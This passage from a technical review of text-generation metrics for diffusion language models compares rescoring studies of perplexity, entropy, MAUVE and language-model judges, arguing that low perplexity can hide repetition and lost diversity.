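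Using their SDE sampler, Jiang and colleagues measured a very different perplexity (17.1) and MAUVE (0.685) for RePlaid. They had trained their own copy with another tokenizer, so the two studies scored different models under the same name. The samplers may also have differed, since Franca and Tong's label for their samples indicates that they did not use self-conditioning, which gives the network its own previous prediction as an input. The model with by far the better perplexity of the two has the lower MAUVE.

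### ELF becomes repetitive with more steps

The second rescoring also includes across-sample token divergence and Kernel Text Discrepancy (KTD), both from Jiang and colleagues, and the number of different word forms expected in 705,115 words.

| Generator (1,024 steps) | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy (nats) | Token divergence (nats) | MAUVE | KTD | Word forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
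| Human | 15.1 | 5.44 | 2.13 | 0.962 | 0.000 | 42,590 |
| Autoregressive | 35.4 | 5.58 | 2.01 | 0.932 | 0.017 | 47,381 |
| LangFlow | 36.2 | 5.25 | 2.15 | 0.900 | 0.027 | 41,763 |
| Duo | 77.2 | 5.54 | 1.93 | 0.855 | 0.056 | 46,842 |
| RePlaid, SDE | 17.1 | 5.28 | 2.10 | 0.685 | 0.028 | 37,384 |
| SEDD | 41.0 | 5.26 | 1.56 | 0.646 | 0.076 | 27,345 |
| MDLM | 42.3 | 5.28 | 1.58 | 0.640 | 0.073 | 27,687 |
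| FLM | 61.6 | 5.34 | 1.23 | 0.253 | 0.173 | 26,560 |
| ELF | 7.3 | 4.74 | 2.29 | 0.006 | 0.088 | 17,034 |

ELF's perplexity is half the human value, but its MAUVE is almost at the minimum of 0.004. Its entropy equals that of a text that uses 114 tokens equally often, compared with 230 for human text, and its samples contain only 40% as many word forms as human text. Its token divergence is slightly above the human value, so different samples use different words. Together, these values suggest that ELF repeats itself within samples rather than producing the same text in every sample. ELF does better on KTD than on MAUVE. Its KTD is just behind those of SEDD and MDLM, while FLM's is the worst by a wide margin.

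*ELF* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that refines continuous vectors and turns them into tokens only at the last step. Its main result uses 32 steps and has a perplexity of 24. A guidance setting controls how strongly the model follows its own earlier prediction, and raising it lowers both perplexity and entropy. The paper treats an entropy below 5.0 nats as a sign of degenerate, repetitive text. ELF's entropy of 4.74 nats with 1,024 steps is below that threshold, whereas ELF-M with 64 steps has an entropy of 5.20 nats and a MAUVE of 0.862.

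Franca and Tong found that as the number of steps increased, the perplexity of the smaller ELF-B and CoBit-M eventually fell below that of human text, while their samples moved steadily further from human text. They measured this with the energy distance, which compares the distances between human and generated texts with the distances within each set. They based these distances on hand-made features of the entities each text mentions and the way its discourse is organised. The causes differed between the models. CoBit-M's Self-BLEU rose sharply, while ELF-B's unigram entropy fell, so reporting entropy alone would have exposed the problem only in ELF-B.

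Additional steps seem to affect ELF much as a lower temperature would. He, Feng and colleagues, who introduced Predictive-State Flows, measured a perplexity of 24.0 and an entropy of 5.16 nats for ELF-B with 32 steps. Between that result and Jiang and colleagues' values, log perplexity falls by about 2.8 for each nat that entropy falls, which is similar to the slopes for other models when only the temperature changes. The comparison is rough because Jiang and colleagues list ELF without its size and the two teams scored the texts differently.

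Hu and colleagues' attempts to make ELF faster show even more clearly that perplexity can mislead. They trained a series of student models to imitate a 64-step ELF in fewer steps. Generating text in a single step, the first student had a perplexity of 4.9 and an entropy of 1.72 nats. After four more rounds of training, the last student had a perplexity of 136.1 and an entropy of 5.26 nats. Judged by perplexity alone, one-step generation had become 28 times worse, even though the extra training had cured its severe repetition.

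### Soft-masking gains on MAUVE, with one reversal

In *Soft-Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Hersche, Moor-Smith and colleagues (2025) feed the model's predictions for blank positions back into the network at the next step, whereas an ordinary masked diffusion sampler discards them. Each blank enters the network as a blend of the blank symbol and the three most likely tokens, with more weight on the tokens when the network is confident. The team trained models of MDLM's size with and without this change and generated 5,000 texts for each setting, using nucleus sampling with p = 0.9.

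With the standard sampler and 1,024 steps, soft-masking cut perplexity from 50.5 to 24.6 and raised MAUVE from 0.034 to 0.596. The soft-masked model had received half as many training updates, because each soft-masking update takes two passes through the network. Hersche and colleagues report that entropy did not fall much, so narrower word choice within samples is unlikely to explain the gain.

The table shows what happened when they added Wang and colleagues' remasking, which turns some finished tokens back into blanks.

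| Steps, with remasking | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, soft-masked | MAUVE, ordinary | MAUVE, soft-masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.5 | 29.9 | 0.075 | 0.316 |
| 256 | 31.1 | 18.1 | 0.199 | 0.667 |
| 512 | 21.8 | 11.4 | 0.292 | 0.559 |
| 1,024 | 28.6 | 17.3 | 0.411 | 0.766 |

The soft-masked model beats the ordinary one in every row on both scores. But between 256 and 512 steps, its perplexity falls from 18.1 to 11.4, below the human value of 14.8, while its MAUVE drops by 0.108. MAUVE drops similarly, from 0.626 to 0.511, for a second soft-masked model with twice as much training.

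Too much revision is a plausible cause. By the formula for Wang and colleagues' schedule, the sampler blanks each position about 5 times in 256 steps and 10 times in 512. In their experiments, MAUVE peaked at around 8 revisions and then declined, while perplexity kept falling. The last row doesn't continue the trend because Hersche and colleagues used a different remasking schedule, with a lower cap, for 1,024 steps.

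Their results also indicate how much MAUVE can vary between training runs. They trained an existing MDLM for another 100,000 steps with soft-masking, using five random seeds. For the standard sampler with 1,024 steps, MAUVE averaged 0.211 with a standard deviation of 0.145. The standard deviation was at most 0.064 in all the other settings, so one unusual run may be responsible for the larger spread. Most published models come from a single run, however, and both rescoring studies had to use them as published.

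### Why two studies disagree about MDLM

Franca and Tong's values for MDLM resemble those of 64-bit sampling, and Jiang and colleagues' resemble those of 32-bit sampling. The size of the gap is also consistent with a difference in numerical precision. MDLM's perplexity differs by a factor of 2.6 between the two studies, and its entropy differs by 0.36 nats. When Amin and colleagues switched MDLM from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers at 1,024 steps, perplexity fell by a factor of 2.5 and entropy by 0.30 nats.

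The results for the other models support this explanation. SEDD's sampler has the same numerical weakness, and its scores differ between the studies by a factor of 2.7 in perplexity and by 0.36 nats in entropy. LangFlow, FLM and the autoregressive model have nearly the same perplexity and entropy in both studies. If Jiang and colleagues had applied nucleus sampling or a lower temperature to every model, the autoregressive model's scores should have differed too. Duo's scores also differ, but with a lower perplexity and a higher entropy, which sharper sampling would not produce.

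Neither paper states the precision of its samplers, so this remains an inference. The vocabulary counts are consistent with it but do not confirm it. In Jiang and colleagues' samples, MDLM uses 35% fewer word forms than human text, and proper nouns make up 6.4% of its words, compared with 10.9% in human text, as expected if rare tokens had become rarer. But FLM has almost the same profile, even though its perplexity and entropy agree across the two studies.

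If the inference is right, it weakens Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that the discrete models vary less across samples than the leading continuous ones. They base this on token divergences of 1.58 for MDLM and 1.56 for SEDD, and accurate sampling would probably raise both values. In Franca and Tong's samples, MDLM's Self-BLEU is 0.044, slightly lower than that of human text. But accurate sampling would make MDLM and SEDD look even worse beside the continuous models on perplexity.

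### What the two studies recommend reporting

Franca and Tong want to measure quality with ratings from a language-model judge that compares pairs of texts, instead of with generative perplexity. They would also report unigram entropy to detect repetition within samples and position-wise entropy to detect collapse across them. To compare whole sets of texts, they recommend several measures built on different representations: MAUVE, the energy distance, the coding divergence and the gradient moment, which compares how human and generated texts would change GPT-2's weights in training. They ask researchers to test several numbers of steps, state the numerical precision, and check that any new measure ranks Franca and Tong's untrained generators last.

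Jiang and colleagues keep perplexity and entropy but put more weight on controls:

- Score a second set of human texts of the same size, to show how much two human samples differ.
- Fix the reference texts, sample count, text length, scorer and encoder for all models, and repeat the generation independently.
- Count exact and near duplicates, repeated four-token sequences, and empty or malformed outputs, and don't remove any of them before scoring.
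- Name in advance any rare kinds of text that matter, and report how often each occurs.
- Save the samples together with the model version, sampler settings, precision and random seeds, so that others can apply new measures to the same texts.

They also want running time reported, because one step can cost more in one model than in another.

The two lists complement each other, but neither paper fully follows its own list in its main comparison of models. Franca and Tong's table has Self-BLEU in place of position-wise entropy, and its human row compares the reference with itself, so it doesn't show the normal difference between two human samples. Jiang and colleagues' table includes a proper human control but leaves out duplicate counts and variation between generation runs. A count of near duplicates would be especially useful for CoBit-M because it would show whether whole texts recur or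 only the boilerplate.

### Larger models and prompted text

The models in both tables are small by current standards and generate text without a prompt. Developers of such models tend to use different scores for prompted tasks. Hu and colleagues, for example, trained versions of ELF-B for three tasks. They scored translations and summaries by their overlap with a reference text, and school mathematics problems by the share of correct answers, which was about 40%.

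Hersche and colleagues also added soft-masking to two larger, seven-billion-parameter diffusion models, Dream-7B and Dream-Coder-7B, and measured how many programming problems they solved. With one step for every four tokens, soft-masking raised Dream-Coder-7B's score on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, from 25.9% to 33.2%. With one step per token, the gain shrank to 1.4 points, and soft-masking slightly lowered Dream-7B's score.

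Such tests measure usefulness more directly than perplexity or MAUVE, but they can't detect a loss of variety. A model that always writes the same correct program for a problem gets a perfect score. Hersche and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which removes most of the variety from the output. To look for collapse in prompted text, a tester would need to draw many answers to the same prompt and compare them with each other.

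## Human and language-model judges against the scores

Automatic scores save testers from reading thousands of texts, so one way to check a score is to see whether human or language-model judges agree with it. But a judge who rates one text at a time can't tell what kinds of text the generator leaves out, so the judges' ratings need checking too.

### Why ratings of single texts can't show lost variety

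Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, use a guessing task to explain why a judge can miss mode collapse. The judge sees one sentence and guesses whether a person or a model produced it. Suppose people use every sentence in some set equally often. A perfect model does the same, while a collapsed model always returns one sentence from the set. Both models produce only sentences that people use, so a judge who doesn't know the model's probabilities does no better than chance against either.

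The best possible guess depends on only two numbers, the probability that people write the sentence and the probability that the model does. If the model's is higher, the judge should guess the model. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore designed a measure, HUSE, that uses estimates of both:

1. Twenty crowdworkers rate how typical each sentence is, from 1 to 5. The average stands in for how often people write it.
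2. The model supplies its own log-probability for the sentence, divided by the sentence's length.
3. A classifier uses both numbers to separate 100 human sentences from 100 generated ones. HUSE is twice its error rate, so 1 means that it can't tell them apart and 0 that it always can.

Running the classifier on the crowdworkers' ratings alone gives a quality score. The diversity score is 1 + HUSE − quality. It falls when adding the model's probabilities helps the classifier identify generated sentences.

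| Task | Temperature | Quality | Diversity | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| News headlines | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Chat replies | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Chat replies | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Lowering the temperature makes the model's headlines and replies almost indistinguishable from human ones if only the human ratings are used. HUSE combines those ratings with the model's probabilities, and with both included, a lower temperature makes the headlines much easier to distinguish from human ones and the replies slightly easier. HUSE needs exact probabilities, which most diffusion samplers don't provide. Studies of diffusion models have mostly asked judges which text they prefer.

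### Rating sixteen generators

Franca and Tong asked four language models (Nemotron-3-Ultra, DeepSeek, GPT-5.4 Nano and MiniMax-M3) to compare texts from the generators in their benchmark. Each judge read two complete texts, in both orders, and either chose the better one or called both good or both bad. They turned the choices into ratings using Elo, a system from chess. Every source starts at 1,500, and beating an equally rated opponent moves 16 points from the loser to the winner.

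Nine people also compared texts from the twelve trained generators and from humans, reading only the first 35 words of each. Franca and Tong kept 300 of these comparisons. The table shows some of the results.

| Text | Generative perplexity | Nemotron's rating | People's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 17.1 | 2,553 | 1,555 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 2,026 | 1,594 |
| ELF-M | 22.0 | 1,817 | 1,628 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 1,691 | 1,459 |
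| Autoregressive | 35.3 | 1,681 | 1,511 |
| LangFlow | 37.0 | 1,527 | 1,552 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 1,505 | 1,406 |
| Duo | 90.8 | 1,447 | 1,451 |
| Phrase bank | 60.7 | 1,294 | not rated |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 679 | not rated |

Perplexity and Nemotron rank the twelve trained generators in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. Adding the four constructed generators reduces the correlation to 0.46. Periodic-400, the repeated list of common tokens, has the second-lowest perplexity of the sixteen and the lowest rating from Nemotron. Perplexity therefore seems to track readability reasonably well as long as no generator's text is predictable for some other reason.

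Franca and Tong recommend replacing perplexity with ratings from a judge such as Nemotron, whose ratings have a correlation of 0.67 with people's. But the published values give a correlation of 0.66 for perplexity, so the human study gives no reason to prefer Nemotron for trained models. The argument for the judge depends on the constructed texts, which people did not rate because they are obviously incoherent.

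CoBit-M causes much of the disagreement between people and the two automatic measures, perplexity and Nemotron. It has the lowest perplexity of the trained models and ranks third in Nemotron's ratings, but ninth in people's. Without it, the correlation with people's ratings rises to 0.89 for perplexity and 0.77 for Nemotron. CoBit-M's samples also overlap with one another more than any other model's, which Nemotron can't penalise because it rates one text at a time. Franca and Tong found that Nemotron's ratings rose as generators became less varied.

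The human ratings are too imprecise to settle small differences. People ranked human text third, behind ELF-M and Plaid, while all four language models ranked it first. In the human ratings, human text trails ELF-M by 73 points, which is less than five wins are worth, and each source took part in only 41 to 49 comparisons. The short openings probably also contributed to the human ranking, since a text that becomes incoherent after a paragraph can still start well.

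They may also explain why MAUVE does poorly here. Its correlation with people's ratings, calculated from the same published values, is 0.39, far below the 0.952 that Pillutla and colleagues reported. The raters in that study read longer texts, all from one family of models.

The language models differed most in how often they declared a tie. Nemotron did so in 22% of comparisons, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 Nano in 58%, and MiniMax-M3 in 93%, usually because it rated both texts as bad. Three of the judges rated every constructed generator below every trained one. MiniMax-M3 had so few decisive comparisons that it ranked randomly drawn common tokens third of 21 sets of texts and the autoregressive model twentieth. Franca and Tong therefore advise against averaging ratings from different judges.

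### Choosing between samplers

Turok and colleagues tested whether the sampler with the best automatic scores is also the one a judge prefers. They compared the three orders for filling blanks described earlier: left to right, most confident prediction first, and largest lead over the second-best token first. They used BD3-LM (110 million parameters) and LLaDA (8 billion), and filled one, two, four or eight positions at a time.

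This gave twelve pairings per model. For each pairing, Claude Sonnet 5 compared about 500 pairs of texts in both orders. Seven pairings per model had a clear winner (the 95% interval for the win rate excluded 50%). The table counts how often each score ranked that winner first.

| Model | Generative perplexity | MAUVE | Exact held-out perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BD3-LM, 110 million | 1 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
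| LLaDA, 8 billion | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

For BD3-LM, perplexity disagrees with the judge on six of the seven clear results, all for the same reason. Each of the six compares left-to-right sampling with another method, and the judge preferred the other method in 66% to 92% of comparisons. The left-to-right text repeated itself, which lowered both its entropy and its perplexity. The sample that ends with "I" repeated 264 times has a perplexity of 4.76, while the garbled but recognisable news report from Poland has a perplexity of 336.1.

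With LLaDA, left-to-right sampling also lost six of the seven clear comparisons, but this time its perplexity was worse too. Turok and colleagues attribute the change to nucleus sampling, which kept 98% of the probability for LLaDA and 90% for BD3-LM, a wider choice of tokens that suppressed the loops. However, LLaDA also continued real 32-token openings, and its texts had 256 tokens instead of 1,024. The experiment doesn't show which difference mattered, so it is weak evidence that perplexity becomes reliable as models grow.

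Perplexity can mislead even when the text doesn't repeat itself. In one pair of LLaDA samples about volcanoes, a fluent news report ends in gibberish, while a rambling first-person account stays coherent. The judge chose the account in both presentation orders and rated it 5 out of 10, against 2 for the report. Yet the report has the lower perplexity, 9.8 against 34.1, because its smooth opening dominates the average over tokens.

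The held-out perplexity in the last column is exact because each sampler picks positions by a fixed rule, so only one sequence of steps can produce a given text. Turok and colleagues replay the rule on human text, revealing the true tokens, and add up the model's log-probabilities for them. When BD3-LM fills eight positions at a time, the perplexity is 240.3 for left-to-right sampling, 165.5 for confidence and 141.3 for the largest lead.

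Repetition can't improve this number, as with any held-out perplexity. But the method doesn't apply to samplers that choose positions at random or revise tokens. It also doesn't account for nucleus sampling, although the judged texts were generated with it.

MAUVE's two misses for BD3-LM are ties, since every sampler scored 0.005. The judge's ratings also tied when BD3-LM filled four or more positions at a time, with every sampler averaging 1.00 on a scale from 1 to 10. The preferences at those speeds are choices between very bad texts, so they are weak evidence of how a judge would rank good ones.

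### Reading eight texts together

None of these judges compared several texts from the same generator, so none could detect across-sample collapse. Amin and colleagues designed GroupEval to detect it. A language model, gpt-oss-120b by default, reads eight texts from one generator without being told which generator produced them.

The judge rates the quality of each text by giving 0, 1 or 2 points each for readability, coherence, substance and freedom from degeneration. The total is rescaled to a scale of 0 to 10, and unusable text gets 0. The judge also sorts the usable texts into kinds by content. A new topic, purpose or genre counts as a new kind, but a paraphrase or a template with different names does not.

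If V of the n texts are usable and a share p_k of those belongs to kind k, the diversity score is

$$\text{diversity} = 10\cdot\frac{V}{n}\cdot\frac{-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k}{\ln n}$$

Suppose a group contains four match reports, two recipes, one product review and one unreadable text. Then V is 7 and the shares are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The entropy is 0.956 nats, so the score is 10 × 7/8 × 0.956/2.079, or 4.0. Eight texts score 10 if each is of a different kind and 0 if all are of the same kind. Four match reports and four recipes score 3.3, the highest score a generator with only two outputs can get.

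Scoring texts in groups of eight can detect only severe collapse. If a generator could produce only 100 texts, each of a different kind and all equally likely, about 75% of its groups would contain no repeats and score a perfect 10. Amin and colleagues therefore warn that a high score doesn't show that a generator covers the variety of human text. The formula also combines variety with usability, so a score can be low because the texts are similar, unreadable or both.

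### A false alarm from entropy

Amin and colleagues used GroupEval to test a sharper sampler for the public MDLM model. The sampler uses a temperature of 0.9 and 32-bit random numbers, which sharpen the probabilities further. They chose these settings by perplexity, requiring an entropy of at least 5 nats for most step counts, before any judge saw the texts. The table shows the change from the standard sampler, which uses a temperature of 1 and 64-bit numbers. The scorer is GPT-2, not GPT-2 Large.

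| Steps | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy (nats) | Judged quality | Judged diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 357.6 → 102.2 | 5.79 → 5.35 | 3.85 → 4.36 | 6.00 → 7.57 |
| 64 | 154.9 → 41.3 | 5.71 → 5.27 | 4.69 → 5.00 | 8.28 → 8.79 |
| 256 | 115.5 → 28.1 | 5.66 → 5.13 | 4.92 → 5.99 | 8.67 → 9.02 |
| 1,024 | 107.1 → 21.8 | 5.63 → 5.01 | 5.15 → 5.47 | 8.07 → 8.75 |

At every step count, the sampler with lower entropy is judged higher in both quality and diversity, so a tester who treats any drop in entropy as a loss of variety would reject the better sampler.

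Judging samplers by how close their entropy is to the human average of about 5.44 nats prevents only some of these mistakes. At 64 steps, the sharper sampler is closer, at 0.17 nats below the average compared with 0.27 above for the standard one. At 1,024 steps, the standard sampler is closer, at 0.19 nats above the average compared with 0.43 below for the sharper one, although the judge rated the standard sampler lower.

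Entropy and variety of content can move in opposite directions because random errors add different words without adding subjects. At 16 steps, sharpening reduced the share of unusable texts from 13.3% to 6.6%. Among the usable texts, the effective number of kinds in a group of eight rose from 4.7 to 5.7, so the diversity score didn't improve only because more texts were usable.

Filling several blanks at once causes some of these errors, like "She sell", and a lower temperature can offset them. Suppose two blanks each take one of two words with equal chance, and the words match in 70% of human texts. A sampler that runs in two equal steps fills both blanks in the same step half the time. It then draws the words independently, so they match only 50% of the time. Otherwise, it fills one blank first and uses that word to predict the other, so they match 70% of the time. Overall, 60% of the pairs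 match, which makes the output more random than human text. If a lower temperature raises the match rate for blanks filled in separate steps to 90%, the overall rate rises to the human 70%.

Amin and colleagues prove that, for almost every distribution of texts, a sampler of this kind with perfect predictions does better at some temperature other than 1. In 279 of 280 small random examples, the better temperature was lower. The theory doesn't show how much of the gain in trained models comes from this effect.

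The evidence is stronger for better quality than for more diversity. Five judges each compared the samplers at all four step counts. The sharper sampler scored higher on quality in all 20 comparisons, although only 13 of the intervals excluded zero. It scored higher on diversity in 16. The gains at 64 steps are small, at 0.31 points for quality and 0.51 for diversity on ten-point scales.

### Lower perplexity without better text

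DiDi-Instruct is a masked diffusion model trained by distillation, in which a student model learns to generate in fewer steps. Amin and colleagues compared it with MDLM by giving the same saved texts to the scorers and the judge. In the table, a perplexity ratio of 2 means DiDi-Instruct's perplexity is half MDLM's. The other columns show MDLM's score minus DiDi-Instruct's.

| Sampler | Steps | Perplexity ratio | Quality, MDLM's lead | Diversity, MDLM's lead |
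|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16 | 4.58 | 0.00 | 2.61 |
| Standard | 64 | 3.78 | 0.20 | 2.76 |
| Standard | 256 | 3.49 | 1.50 | 2.11 |
| Standard | 1,024 | 3.31 | 0.77 | 2.61 |
| Sharper | 16 | 2.33 | 1.19 | 4.65 |
| Sharper | 64 | 2.19 | 0.41 | 1.79 |
| Sharper | 256 | 1.76 | 0.72 | 3.04 |
| Sharper | 1,024 | 1.48 | 1.06 | 2.22 |

DiDi-Instruct has lower perplexity than MDLM in all eight comparisons, by a factor of 1.5 to 4.7, whether the scorer is GPT-2 Large or the much newer and stronger Qwen3-8B-Base. Yet its judged quality is never higher, and its diversity is always lower.

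Entropy doesn't clearly reveal DiDi-Instruct's lower diversity either. With the standard sampler and 16 steps, its entropy is 5.43 nats, almost exactly the human average, while MDLM's is 5.79. DiDi-Instruct therefore looks closer to human text than MDLM on both perplexity and entropy, but the judge found no difference in quality and rated DiDi-Instruct's diversity 2.61 points lower.

Amin and colleagues noticed that DiDi-Instruct often repeats chunks of sensible sentences, much like Jiang and colleagues' human passages that restart halfway through. This repetition can explain the low perplexity, but it can't fully explain the low diversity scores, because those depend on differences between texts. With the sharper sampler and 16 steps, DiDi-Instruct scored only 2.0 for diversity, below the 3.3 that two equally common kinds of text would score. Its samples must have been very similar, often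 unusable, or some of each.

These comparisons use only 40 texts per model and setting. The researchers split them into five groups of eight and regrouped them once for a second reading. With so few texts, the consistent direction across eight settings is more convincing than any single difference. The judges were less consistent about smaller changes. The sharper sampler roughly halved DiDi-Instruct's perplexity, but none of the default judge's intervals showed a clear change in quality, and one of the other judges preferred the standard sampler.

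Amin and colleagues tested whether a version of GroupEval's quality score, with instructions suited to the task, could recognise correct answers from two larger diffusion models. Without seeing the answer key, the judge scored a correct solution higher than an incorrect one about 91% of the time for school mathematics and 96% for programming, counting ties as half. Those tasks have right answers, unlike unprompted web text. Amin and colleagues did not run a study with people to validate GroupEval, so they did not check whether people would sort texts by content as the judge does.
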